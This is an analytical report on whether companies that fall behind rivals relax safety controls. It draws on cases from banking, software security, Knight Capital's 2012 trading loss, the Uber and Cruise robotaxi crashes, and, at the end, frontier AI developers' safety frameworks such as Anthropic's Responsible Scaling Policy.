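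The rating agencies rated mortgage securities generously until the housing boom ended, when they had to downgrade thousands that they had rated AAA. Congress tightened supervision of the agencies in 2010, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

### Three cases and the four tests

| Test | UBS | Washington Mutual | Moody's and S&P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the firm behind? | Yes, in fixed-income revenue | Not in market share | No, they led the market |
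| Did it think the gap costly? | Yes, in documents from before the losses | It wanted higher margins, with little sign that a rival's lead was the reason | They had no gap, but may have feared losing customers |
| Did it relax a control to catch up? | Partly: it set limits late and kept funding cheap to support growth | It relaxed many, mainly to earn more | Ratings became less accurate, but not to catch up |
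| Did leaders behave differently? | Some cut back earlier, while Citigroup and Merrill Lynch took similar risks | No, Countrywide loosened too | The leaders were the ones that loosened |

Of the three firms, only UBS was clearly trying to catch up, and its managers understood the risk they were taking less than those at the other two. WaMu was in a much stronger position than UBS, yet it removed its checks the most deliberately of the three.

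### What a bank has to lose

Another explanation for these cases is based on the future profit a firm expects. A bank that fails loses all of its charter value, or franchise value, which is what its right to stay in business is worth, apart from the assets it already owns.

Suppose a gamble offers a bank a 90 percent chance of an extra $500 million and a 10 percent chance of failure. The expected gain is $450 million. If the bank's future profits are worth $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the owners should refuse. If those profits are worth only $3 billion, the expected loss falls to $300 million, and the owners gain on average by accepting. The break-even point is $4.5 billion in future profits. Deposit insurance strengthens the incentive to gamble, because insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money or demand more interest when a bank takes more risk.

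Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why US banks got into trouble in the 1980s, after deposit insurance had seemed to work well for decades. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced charter values, leading banks to take riskier assets and hold less capital. He tested this on large US bank holding companies from the 1970s and 1980s, using the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value as a sign of how much it had to lose. Banks with higher ratios held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them less likely to fail.

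On this account, a firm that has fallen behind might relax its controls even if it has no hope of catching up, because it has less to lose. A leader whose future profits are shrinking might do the same, which is one way to interpret what happened at Moody's and S&P when Fitch grew.

Later research has challenged the idea that competition makes banks riskier. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects. More competition could therefore make banks safer. With Abu Jalal, they later found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. Competition can raise and lower risk at the same time, so the result may depend on which effect is stronger in a given market.

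Keeley's reasoning also assumes that a bank knows it is gambling, because the fear of losing a valuable business can only restrain a firm from risks it recognizes. UBS had an extremely valuable wealth-management business and put it at risk because its managers believed that AAA securities were nearly safe.

### Banks whose risk managers had power

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) tested whether stronger internal controls at a bank reduced its risk. They scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was one of its best-paid executives.

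Banks with high risk-management scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that private firms had issued without government backing, and faced less risk of extreme losses in 2007 and 2008. Careful banks might choose both strong risk managers and safe investments, so Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time from 2000 to 2008. After controlling for size, profitability and how the chief executive was paid, they still found that stronger risk management went with lower risk.

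Having a risk officer is not enough to control a bank's risk. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, concerns a US law passed after the crisis that required large banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers. The paper raises the possibility that banks obeyed the law but treated the new posts as a nuisance. WaMu had chief risk officers while it pursued its high-risk strategy, but management overrode one and dismissed the next.

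In the published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management went on to earn a higher return on their assets. This bears on whether weakening its risk managers helps a bank catch up, but it cannot show whether banks that are behind are more likely to do so than banks that are ahead, because the study did not compare the two groups. The period includes both the boom and the crash. In 2006, a bank comparing itself with its competitors would have seen only the profits they were making from mortgages, and its board could easily have concluded that its risk managers were holding it back.

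## Software security and the Knight Capital trading loss

Unlike a bank that has issued a bad mortgage, a software company can fix its product after customers start using it, and sending everyone the same patch costs almost nothing. This gives software companies a reason to cut testing short, whether they are ahead or behind. August and Niculescu (2013) list the benefits of an early release: the product sells for longer before becoming outdated, users' error reports make bugs cheaper to find, and the company may be first to market. Microsoft credited such reports with helping it remove more than half the errors in Office XP.

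Early customers also attract more customers. *Economics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how 40 to 50 start-ups were building social networks in the mid-2000s. Once Facebook began to pull ahead, young people had to join it because their friends were there. A start-up that had spent an extra six months on security might have launched too late to attract users.

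Customers find it expensive to switch from software they already use. In Anderson's example, an office with 100 staff has paid $150 per person for Microsoft Office and could save $15,000 by switching to a free program. If retraining staff and converting files would cost more than that, the office stays with Microsoft. Presumably it would also tolerate some security flaws rather than switch, especially since buyers can rarely tell how secure a program is until something goes wrong.

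### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the choice between testing a product longer and releasing it with bugs. The argument depends on the fact that writing a patch costs the same for a thousand customers as for a million.

Suppose a program is finished except for one flaw, which three more months of testing would remove. Selling it without that delay earns an extra $30 per customer. Until the patch arrives, the flaw costs the company $5 per customer in complaints and lost goodwill, and the patch costs $2 million more than fixing the flaw before release. The net gain from early release is therefore $25 per customer, minus $2 million.

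| Customers | Gain before the patch | Extra cost of the patch | Net result of releasing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $1.25 million | $2 million | Loses $0.75 million |
| 80,000 | $2 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| 1,000,000 | $25 million | $2 million | Gains $23 million |

A kitchen appliance maker with the same figures would have to replace a part in every machine. If each replacement cost $40, the company would lose $15 per customer by releasing early, no matter how many customers it had.

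In this example the large company releases early and the small one keeps testing, the reverse of what the claim about laggards predicts. Arora, Caulkins and Telang found a similar result when they added a competitor to their model. The firm offering customers more value released a product with more bugs at first, and made up for it by releasing it sooner and spending more on patches.

The $5 matters as much as the number of customers. If the flaw costs each customer $40 but customers can't trace most of that harm to the program, the company still gains by releasing early. If it had to pay the full $40, releasing early would lose it $10 per customer, so it would test first.

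Releasing early can also be good for customers, who get the product sooner. The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) finds that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. That conclusion is harder to apply to security flaws, because an infected computer can attack machines whose owners never bought the program, a problem Anderson compares to pollution.

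A patch also protects only the people who install it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted English hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. And a patch cannot undo some harm, such as a crash caused by faulty software in a driverless car.

### Rivals and the speed of repairs

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, found that software vendors with more rivals patched security flaws faster, which is evidence against the idea that competition weakens security controls in general. They separated two ways in which other companies might speed up a vendor's patching.

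Competition led software vendors to release patches 52 days earlier on average, because customers compare similar products and punish vendors that are slow to patch. The threat of disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days. Several companies' products often share a flaw, and when one company patches it, attackers learn that the flaw exists and can look for it in the others.

The later version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), relied on the fact that some flaws affect many vendors and others only a few. Vendors responded both to direct rivals and to companies in other markets that had the same flaw.

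The 2005 study also found that a company with 10 percent higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. If that relationship held over a wider range, a company with twice the sales would patch about 18 days sooner. Smaller sellers did have the weaker control, but probably because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a patch. Being slow to repair a flaw does not help them catch up with larger sellers.

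Web browsers show a different pattern. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied 586 browser flaws that researchers had reported to vendors between 2007 and 2016. After adjusting for the flaw's severity, the software's age and the date of the report, Jo found that vendors released a patch about 5 days sooner after a report when they had one fewer competitor.

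Jo's explanation starts from the fact that browsers are free, so vendors have to compete on quality. In the model, some users are loyal to their browser and the rest divide themselves among vendors in proportion to security. Each vendor then chooses a security level of

*s* = √[(1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)*a* / (*n*²*φ*)]

where *n* is the number of vendors, *B* the share of users who are loyal, *a* the revenue per user and *φ* the cost of security. A monopolist spends nothing, because its users have nowhere to go. Two vendors spend the most. With four, each chooses a level 13 percent lower than with two, and with eight, 34 percent lower, since an improvement wins each vendor a smaller slice of the market. Loyalty weakens the incentive as well: if half of all users will never switch, security falls by 29 percent.

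Having fewer competitors did less to speed up patching by a vendor that dominated the market, as the model predicts. The dominant vendor was also slower to patch for a given number of competitors. But about three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the findings apply more to Microsoft than to vendors in general. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, reached the same main conclusions with data from 2009 to 2018.

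The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because Arora, Forman and colleagues counted companies that shared a flaw, across many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003, while Jo counted all the companies in one market. How vendors make money may matter too. In a theoretical model by de Corniere and Taylor, firms that compete on price always provide too little security, while platforms funded by advertising may provide too much, because security helps them take users from one another.

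All these studies measure how quickly a company fixes security flaws after it releases a product. Pressure from the same rival could lead a company to rush out a product with many flaws and then to patch them quickly.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft had dominated personal computing since the 1990s, so its neglect of security is hard to blame on falling behind. A former employee, writing in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), describes security as a low priority at Microsoft until early 2002. On 15 January that year, Bill Gates, the chairman, sent all staff a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates wrote that Microsoft had won users by adding features, but now needed to "choose security" when the two conflicted.

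The next month Microsoft's Windows division stopped writing new code for Windows .NET Server, the upcoming server version of Windows. The halt was to last a month, while the developers took security training and began reviewing the existing code, according to *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002).

The pressure came largely from customers. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that spread between machines by themselves, hit Microsoft products. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of Microsoft's web server. In October 2001 the team building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, found so many security bugs that it paused development to look for more. In December Howard explained security flaws to Gates in a two-hour meeting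 and gave him a book on the subject, which Gates read within days.

Gates's memo gives commercial reasons. It describes businesses that were slow to move online because they did not trust the available systems, and warns that a flaw in one product could damage customers' view of the whole company. *Gates* (Fisher, 2002), a report in the trade paper eWeek, likewise links the memo to the upcoming launch of .NET and to Microsoft's reputation for poor security.

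Microsoft's position was much weaker in these markets than on the desktop. A company could run its website on a competitor's server far more easily than it could replace Windows on every employee's computer, and .NET still had to win customers. Microsoft seems to have strengthened its controls because it needed to attract business. Its dominance on the desktop may have made the halt less risky, since few desktop customers were likely to leave over a month's delay to a server product.

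There were reasons to doubt the memo. The Register suspected a public relations exercise, noting that Microsoft had taken years to make a simple change that stopped its email program, Outlook, from launching malicious attachments. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, though he thought it more likely to succeed because it came from top management. The halt in coding is stronger evidence of commitment, because Microsoft gave up working time for it. Some of the changes also lasted. Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, and it later applied one set of security requirements to all its products.

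Microsoft therefore fails the first of the four tests, at least for the period just before the memo. It was a leader that had under-invested in security, and it invested more because it feared losing customers. Some of the neglect may date from the mid-1990s, when Microsoft was hurrying to catch up with Netscape in web browsers, but the memo attributes it to a preference for features and mentions no rival.

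### Zoom freezes its features

The video-call company Zoom went through something similar, much faster. The pandemic increased its daily meeting participants from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Strangers began breaking into school lessons and business calls, and researchers found that Zoom's encryption was weaker than it had advertised. On 1 April, its chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that Zoom would stop adding features for 90 days and put its engineers to work on safety and privacy.

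Zoom led its market by then, and it too tightened its controls under scrutiny from customers. Its conduct in 2018 fits the claim about laggards better. Zoom was still challenging larger companies such as Cisco and Microsoft when it installed a hidden program on Apple computers. According to a later complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, the program bypassed a Safari safeguard that asked users to confirm before a meeting opened, so they could join a call with one less click.

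That partly passes the third test, because Zoom bypassed a control to make its product more convenient. It is less certain that Zoom did so to close a gap with its rivals, since a market leader would also want its product to open with one click.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a software error. Knight later settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years:

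1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once turned on Power Peg.
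4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work.
5. On 1 August seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which no longer knew when to stop.

The eighth server sent millions of orders in response to 212 small ones from Knight's customers, which produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost roughly $10 million a minute. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 percent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

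Knight had several chances to prevent or reduce the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight did not expect staff to treat such messages as alarms. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, and the total grew to more than 3,000 times that amount because nothing connected the limit to the system sending the orders. Staff watching the main risk screen had to know each limit by heart. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

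### Was Knight in a hurry?

The start date of the exchange's programme is the best evidence of competitive pressure. Knight had about four weeks between the programme's approval and its launch, and a broker that was not ready might have lost orders to competitors. But the SEC's order does not mention competitors or any decision to save time, and Knight installed the software in stages over several days, which suggests some care.

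Knight also lacked these controls well before it faced the deadline. It had left Power Peg in place since 2003 and skipped the retest in 2005. For at least a year before the loss, it had been breaking an SEC rule that required brokers to guard against erroneous orders. A second technician could probably have checked eight servers in well under a day, so skipping that check would hardly have helped Knight meet the deadline. Companies that now let AI write their code face a harder choice, because reviewing all of that code takes far longer.

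Weak management explains Knight's loss better than competitive pressure does. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had an automatic shutdown that triggered when its losses grew too large, so the firm knew how to build such controls. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could also send bad orders.

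The SEC order doesn't discuss motives, but its purpose was to establish whether Knight broke the rules, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody there felt rushed. Internal emails from July 2012 might show that someone did. On the published record, though, Knight fails the first two tests. It was a market leader, handling about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, and nothing shows that it was worried about a gap with its competitors.

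The result of the third test is mixed. Knight had failed to build controls that the law required and that some of its staff already used, which counts as relaxing them, but nothing in the order links that failure to an effort to catch up with other firms.

The SEC had also recently acted against two other leaders, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, over weaknesses in their systems and procedures. Those cases involved different controls, so they don't show whether Knight's closest competitors checked their installations more carefully. Some competitors may also have skipped the second check but never left a server out of an installation.

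In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). By then Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

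## Uber's and Cruise's driverless cars

Driverless car companies are AI developers that have to test their product among people who never agreed to take part. The software uses cameras, radar and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) to identify objects around the car, predicts where each one will go, and steers and brakes accordingly. Until the software is good enough to drive alone, an employee sits behind the wheel to take over when it fails.

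Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. The ride-hailing company Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015, and General Motors (GM) bought the start-up Cruise in 2016. Uber and GM have since given up, each after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian.

### How far behind Uber was

Developers measure progress by how far a car travels before a human has to take over. In early March 2017, Uber's operators in Arizona took over about once per mile, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Morris (2017) reported that the rate had got slightly worse since January. A year later, Uber was still struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per takeover. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* compares this with almost 5,600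 miles for Waymo and more than 1,200 for Cruise.

Uber and Waymo counted takeovers differently and drove on different roads, and Waymo's published figures left out routine takeovers. But even if Waymo's true figure was ten times worse, its cars still went over 40 times as far between takeovers as Uber's. On the 11.2-mile loop that Uber used in Tempe, Arizona, 13 miles per takeover means one on almost every lap, compared with one every 500 laps at Waymo's published rate.

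Waymo also sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken trade secrets to Uber, where he led the self-driving unit. Uber fired him that May and settled the suit the following February for $245 million in stock, according to CityLab (2018). The evidence included a text message in which Levandowski described the contest as a race where second place was the first loser.

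Uber's leaders thought falling behind on driverless cars could destroy the company. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, told an interviewer in 2016 that Uber would be finished if a competitor launched a cheaper driverless network first. Uber was making large losses, and driverless cars would remove its biggest cost, the driver. CityLab points out that GM and Ford could keep selling cars in the meantime, while Uber may have needed the technology as soon as possible.

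Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, considered closing the unit in 2017 but became convinced that it mattered to Uber's long-term prospects, according to Boing Boing (2018). Managers in Arizona planned to take him on a ride in April 2018 in which nobody would need to touch the wheel. They also hoped to launch a driverless service there by that December, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

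### The safeguards missing in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted too late that she would cross the car's path. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

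The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes five safeguards that Uber had removed, weakened or never properly built.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | What Uber gained |
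|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Uber had removed this person in September–October 2017 | More test cars on the road |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | No need to make the two systems work together |
| Immediate hard braking | The software waited one second, then braked hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely | Fewer sudden stops for false alarms |
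| Monitoring of operators | Cameras filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched | Supervisors' time |
| Safety plan and dedicated safety manager | Neither existed; the head of operations covered safety | Fewer staff and procedures |

None of the NTSB's 19 findings connects these gaps to competition. The strongest evidence of a link is Uber's statement to investigators that using one operator per car let it increase the number of test vehicles. Its cars had driven one million miles by September 2017 and two million by December, though Uber was also hiring quickly, which may have contributed to the growth.

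Uber denied relaxing a control. A spokesperson told CityLab that the second person had only taken notes, which the company could do later from the car's logs. Two former operators disagreed, saying that a partner kept the driver alert. One added that the partner also watched for people about to step into the road. The NTSB also concluded that removing the partner took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. According to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), operations manager Robbie Miller had emailed Uber's executives days before the crash, asking them to put a second person back in each car.

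Uber had a technical reason to switch off Volvo's braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. But Volvo's simulations suggested that its system would have avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which command should take priority. Both systems were running together nine months later, so a less hurried company could probably have removed the obstacle before testing.

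The rule about hard braking also affected the impact speed. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked at the software's maximum from that moment, instead of gradually increasing the braking as Uber had set it to do, it would have hit at around 20 mph rather than 39 mph.

Business Insider connects that rule to the planned demonstrations. In November 2017 a product document called for no more than one "bad experience" per ride, such as a jolt, at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers emailed that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. The timing suggests a link, but the engineers gave safety as their reason. They said a sudden stop for a false alarm could cause a crash if neither the operator nor other drivers reacted in time.

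Uber's lapses in the last two safeguards look more like neglect than a response to falling behind. Uber had a technical system safety team, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, but nobody whose only job was the safety of its road testing. Supervisors already knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators doing so, retrained nine and fired nine, but it still did not routinely check the videos.

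### Haste, complacency or bad management

Seven current and former Uber employees told Business Insider about pressure to catch up with competitors, and some described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. They spoke after the fatal crash, when such pressure is easiest to remember, and Uber said only a few people had received those bonuses. The documents from before the crash are better evidence, and they show that Uber was behind its competitors and working to deadlines.

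The way Uber measured its progress may itself have been a hazard. If a company wants more miles per takeover, its operators have a reason not to take over when they should. Uber later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". A firm trying to catch up on this measure can therefore weaken human oversight without changing any rule.

The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, gave nearly the opposite explanation in a statement attached to the report. He wrote that Uber dropped the second person because testing was going so well, and called this complacency. His explanation is hard to reconcile with a fleet that could not reliably go 13 miles without help, though managers who saw takeovers becoming rarer may have grown overconfident.

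Poor management explains much of the rest. Business Insider's sources said that the Pittsburgh and San Francisco offices feuded and that teams did not know which features other teams had switched off. Arizona also had almost no rules for testing, so no regulator was likely to notice a missing safety plan.

Uber's unit opened six years after Google's and was behind from the start. It never had a period when it was level with Waymo and had a proper safety plan, so the missing plan is weak evidence about the effect of falling behind. The removal of the second operator is much stronger evidence, because Uber had the control, knew it was far behind, and dropped the control in a way that put more cars on the road. On that decision Uber meets the first three tests better than UBS did, though Uber never accepted that the second person was there for safety.

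By early 2018 Waymo, the leader, was testing some cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, so it had gone further than Uber in removing people. But Waymo's cars needed help far less often. A step that is reasonable for the leader can be reckless for a firm that is behind, so counting the controls each firm had removed would misleadingly make Waymo look less careful than Uber.

### Cruise, which was barely behind

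Cruise is a weaker example of a firm that had fallen behind. In June 2022 it became the first company to sell driverless rides in San Francisco, while Waymo was still seeking permission, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). Cruise also averaged about 96,000 miles per takeover that year, compared with Waymo's 17,000, according to California's figures. But Waymo had a longer record, having carried members of the public without a driver in the Phoenix area since 2020, and its parent company, Alphabet, had more money than GM.

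Cruise expanded fast while losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In 2023 Cruise was operating in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin and preparing to enter several other cities. San Francisco officials objected that stalled robotaxis were blocking traffic and emergency vehicles, but in August California allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides throughout the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

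On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side-on collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its statements to the press and its first report to the federal road safety regulator. The Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the car moved again. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits, and the company soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

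Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but the internet connection was poor and the employees did not then mention the dragging aloud. It found no proof that they meant to deceive, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

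Some employees told the New York Times that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, had put speed ahead of safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo. That supports the idea that Cruise was racing. But the fault in San Francisco was a design error, and nobody has shown that Cruise removed a particular safeguard to save time. Cruise did weaken outside oversight after the crash, apparently to protect its reputation. The case is a better fit for race models in which close rivals endanger each other than for a claim about firms that have fallen behind.

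### Waymo's record, and Tesla's monitors

Waymo expanded more slowly and had fewer serious accidents. Newsio (2023) reports that in its first million driverless miles, Waymo had two crashes that it considered serious enough for a federal database. In the worse one, a driver looking at a phone hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's cars also bumped into a construction pylon, a car park barrier and a shopping cart. Waymo's researchers later studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than they would expect from human drivers on the same kinds of road.

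That comparison comes from the company itself, and Zipper (2026) is sceptical of claims that robotaxis are already making roads safer. Waymo has also had failures. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the NTSB began investigating how its cars behaved around school buses. A leading firm can also expand to new cities faster than it can adapt its safety controls.

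Tesla is the clearest recent laggard among companies offering robotaxi rides. It opened its service in Austin in June 2025, nearly five years after Waymo's first public driverless rides. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2022 that Tesla would be worth almost nothing without self-driving technology. Yet Tesla kept an employee in each car as a safety monitor, a control that Waymo had given up. Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026.

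So Tesla was behind and thought the gap extremely costly, but it still started cautiously, at least in this respect. It was less cautious in its choice of sensors. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, so that one sensor can catch what another misses, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. If lidar is a standard safeguard, Tesla has left that safeguard out. Musk says the extra sensors are unnecessary, and omitting them also makes the cars cheaper.

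Crash counts do not yet settle the matter. Tesla had reported more than a dozen crashes in Austin by early 2026, but its fleet was small and many of the crashes were minor. Its monitors also prevent crashes that the software would have had alone, so the count is a weaker measure of the software than Waymo's. The older measure, miles per takeover, is not much help either. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, gives nearly 20,000 miles for Waymo and 60,000 for Amazon's Zoox, but few people would conclude from this that Zoox, a much smaller service, leads the industry.

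### Accidents in a young technology

New technologies have accidents, and Uber's crash in Tempe could have happened to any company. Until then, Uber's record looked ordinary. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller's email described a worse record, with accidents nearly every other day, although that may include damage that occurred while people were driving.

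One death is not enough to estimate a fatality rate reliably. Uber's cars had probably driven about three million miles, and American drivers kill someone roughly once every 80 million miles, so Uber's record looks more than 25 times worse. But if the true risk was a tenth of the rate that one death implies, there was still about a 10 percent chance of a death in three million miles. Chance could account for much of the difference between Uber and its rivals.

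The details of the crash weaken this objection. Everyone involved expected immature software to misidentify people sometimes, which is why the cars had operators. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the collision. Volvo's standard braking system would probably have prevented it too. The software failed because the technology was young, but Uber had chosen to run it with fewer ways to catch its mistakes.

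Luck could still have mattered more than rank in deciding which company had the first fatal crash. Choi and colleagues say their model of release timing also applies to driverless cars, because firms learn about a shared technology from one another's accidents. Other firms could learn mainly about supervision from this crash, and Business Insider reported that Waymo and GM never stopped their road tests.

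### What the accidents cost

Removing the second operator saved Uber little compared with what it lost. In early 2018 the company had about 400 operators. At $60,000 each, another 400 would have cost $24 million a year, or 4 percent of the unit's annual spending by Business Insider's lower estimate of $600 million. After the crash, Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months, during which the unit would have spent about $450 million at that rate. Some of that money still paid for useful development. If all of it had been wasted, the saving would have been worth the risk only if removing the second operator raised the yearly chance of such a crash by less than about 5 percentage points.

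Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, closed its Tempe site and dismissed the staff there. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Uber had removed a control to gain test miles but ended up with far fewer. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to TechYes' *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*.

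Cruise paid fines of $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. Losing its permits harmed the company far more. Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason. But Cruise had spent most of the previous year rebuilding while Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

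Uber's programme lasted longer after its accident. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of driverless cars, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The deal valued the unit at about $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before. Uber has so far survived without its own driverless cars, which Kalanick had feared it could not do. By May 2025 it was offering rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and preparing to do the same in Atlanta, according to Slashdot's *Uber says Waymo autonomous vehicles outperforming 99 of human drivers in Austin*.

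## The leading AI developers and their safety policies

Uber removed an existing control when it took the second operator out of its test cars. At the companies that train the most capable AI models, many of the disputed controls do not exist yet, because the developers promised to build them only once their models became dangerous enough to need them. A developer can withdraw such a promise without changing anything it does today. It can also cut its testing without withdrawing any promises.

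Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most capable models. All three have made safety promises that depend on what competitors do, and OpenAI has reportedly cut the time it gives testers. This would be surprising if mainly firms that fall behind relax controls, because the leaders should then have stood by their promises and kept up their testing. But OpenAI and Anthropic also held back training runs in 2026, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

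### What a safety framework commits a developer to

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Most of the commitments take an if-then form. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must add filters that block requests for such help and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

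Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of the policy's third version (2026). Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies now have one. Both work on AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but the views are their own.

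Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about the models that would need them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its exception

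Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied the company would stop if the safeguards were not ready.

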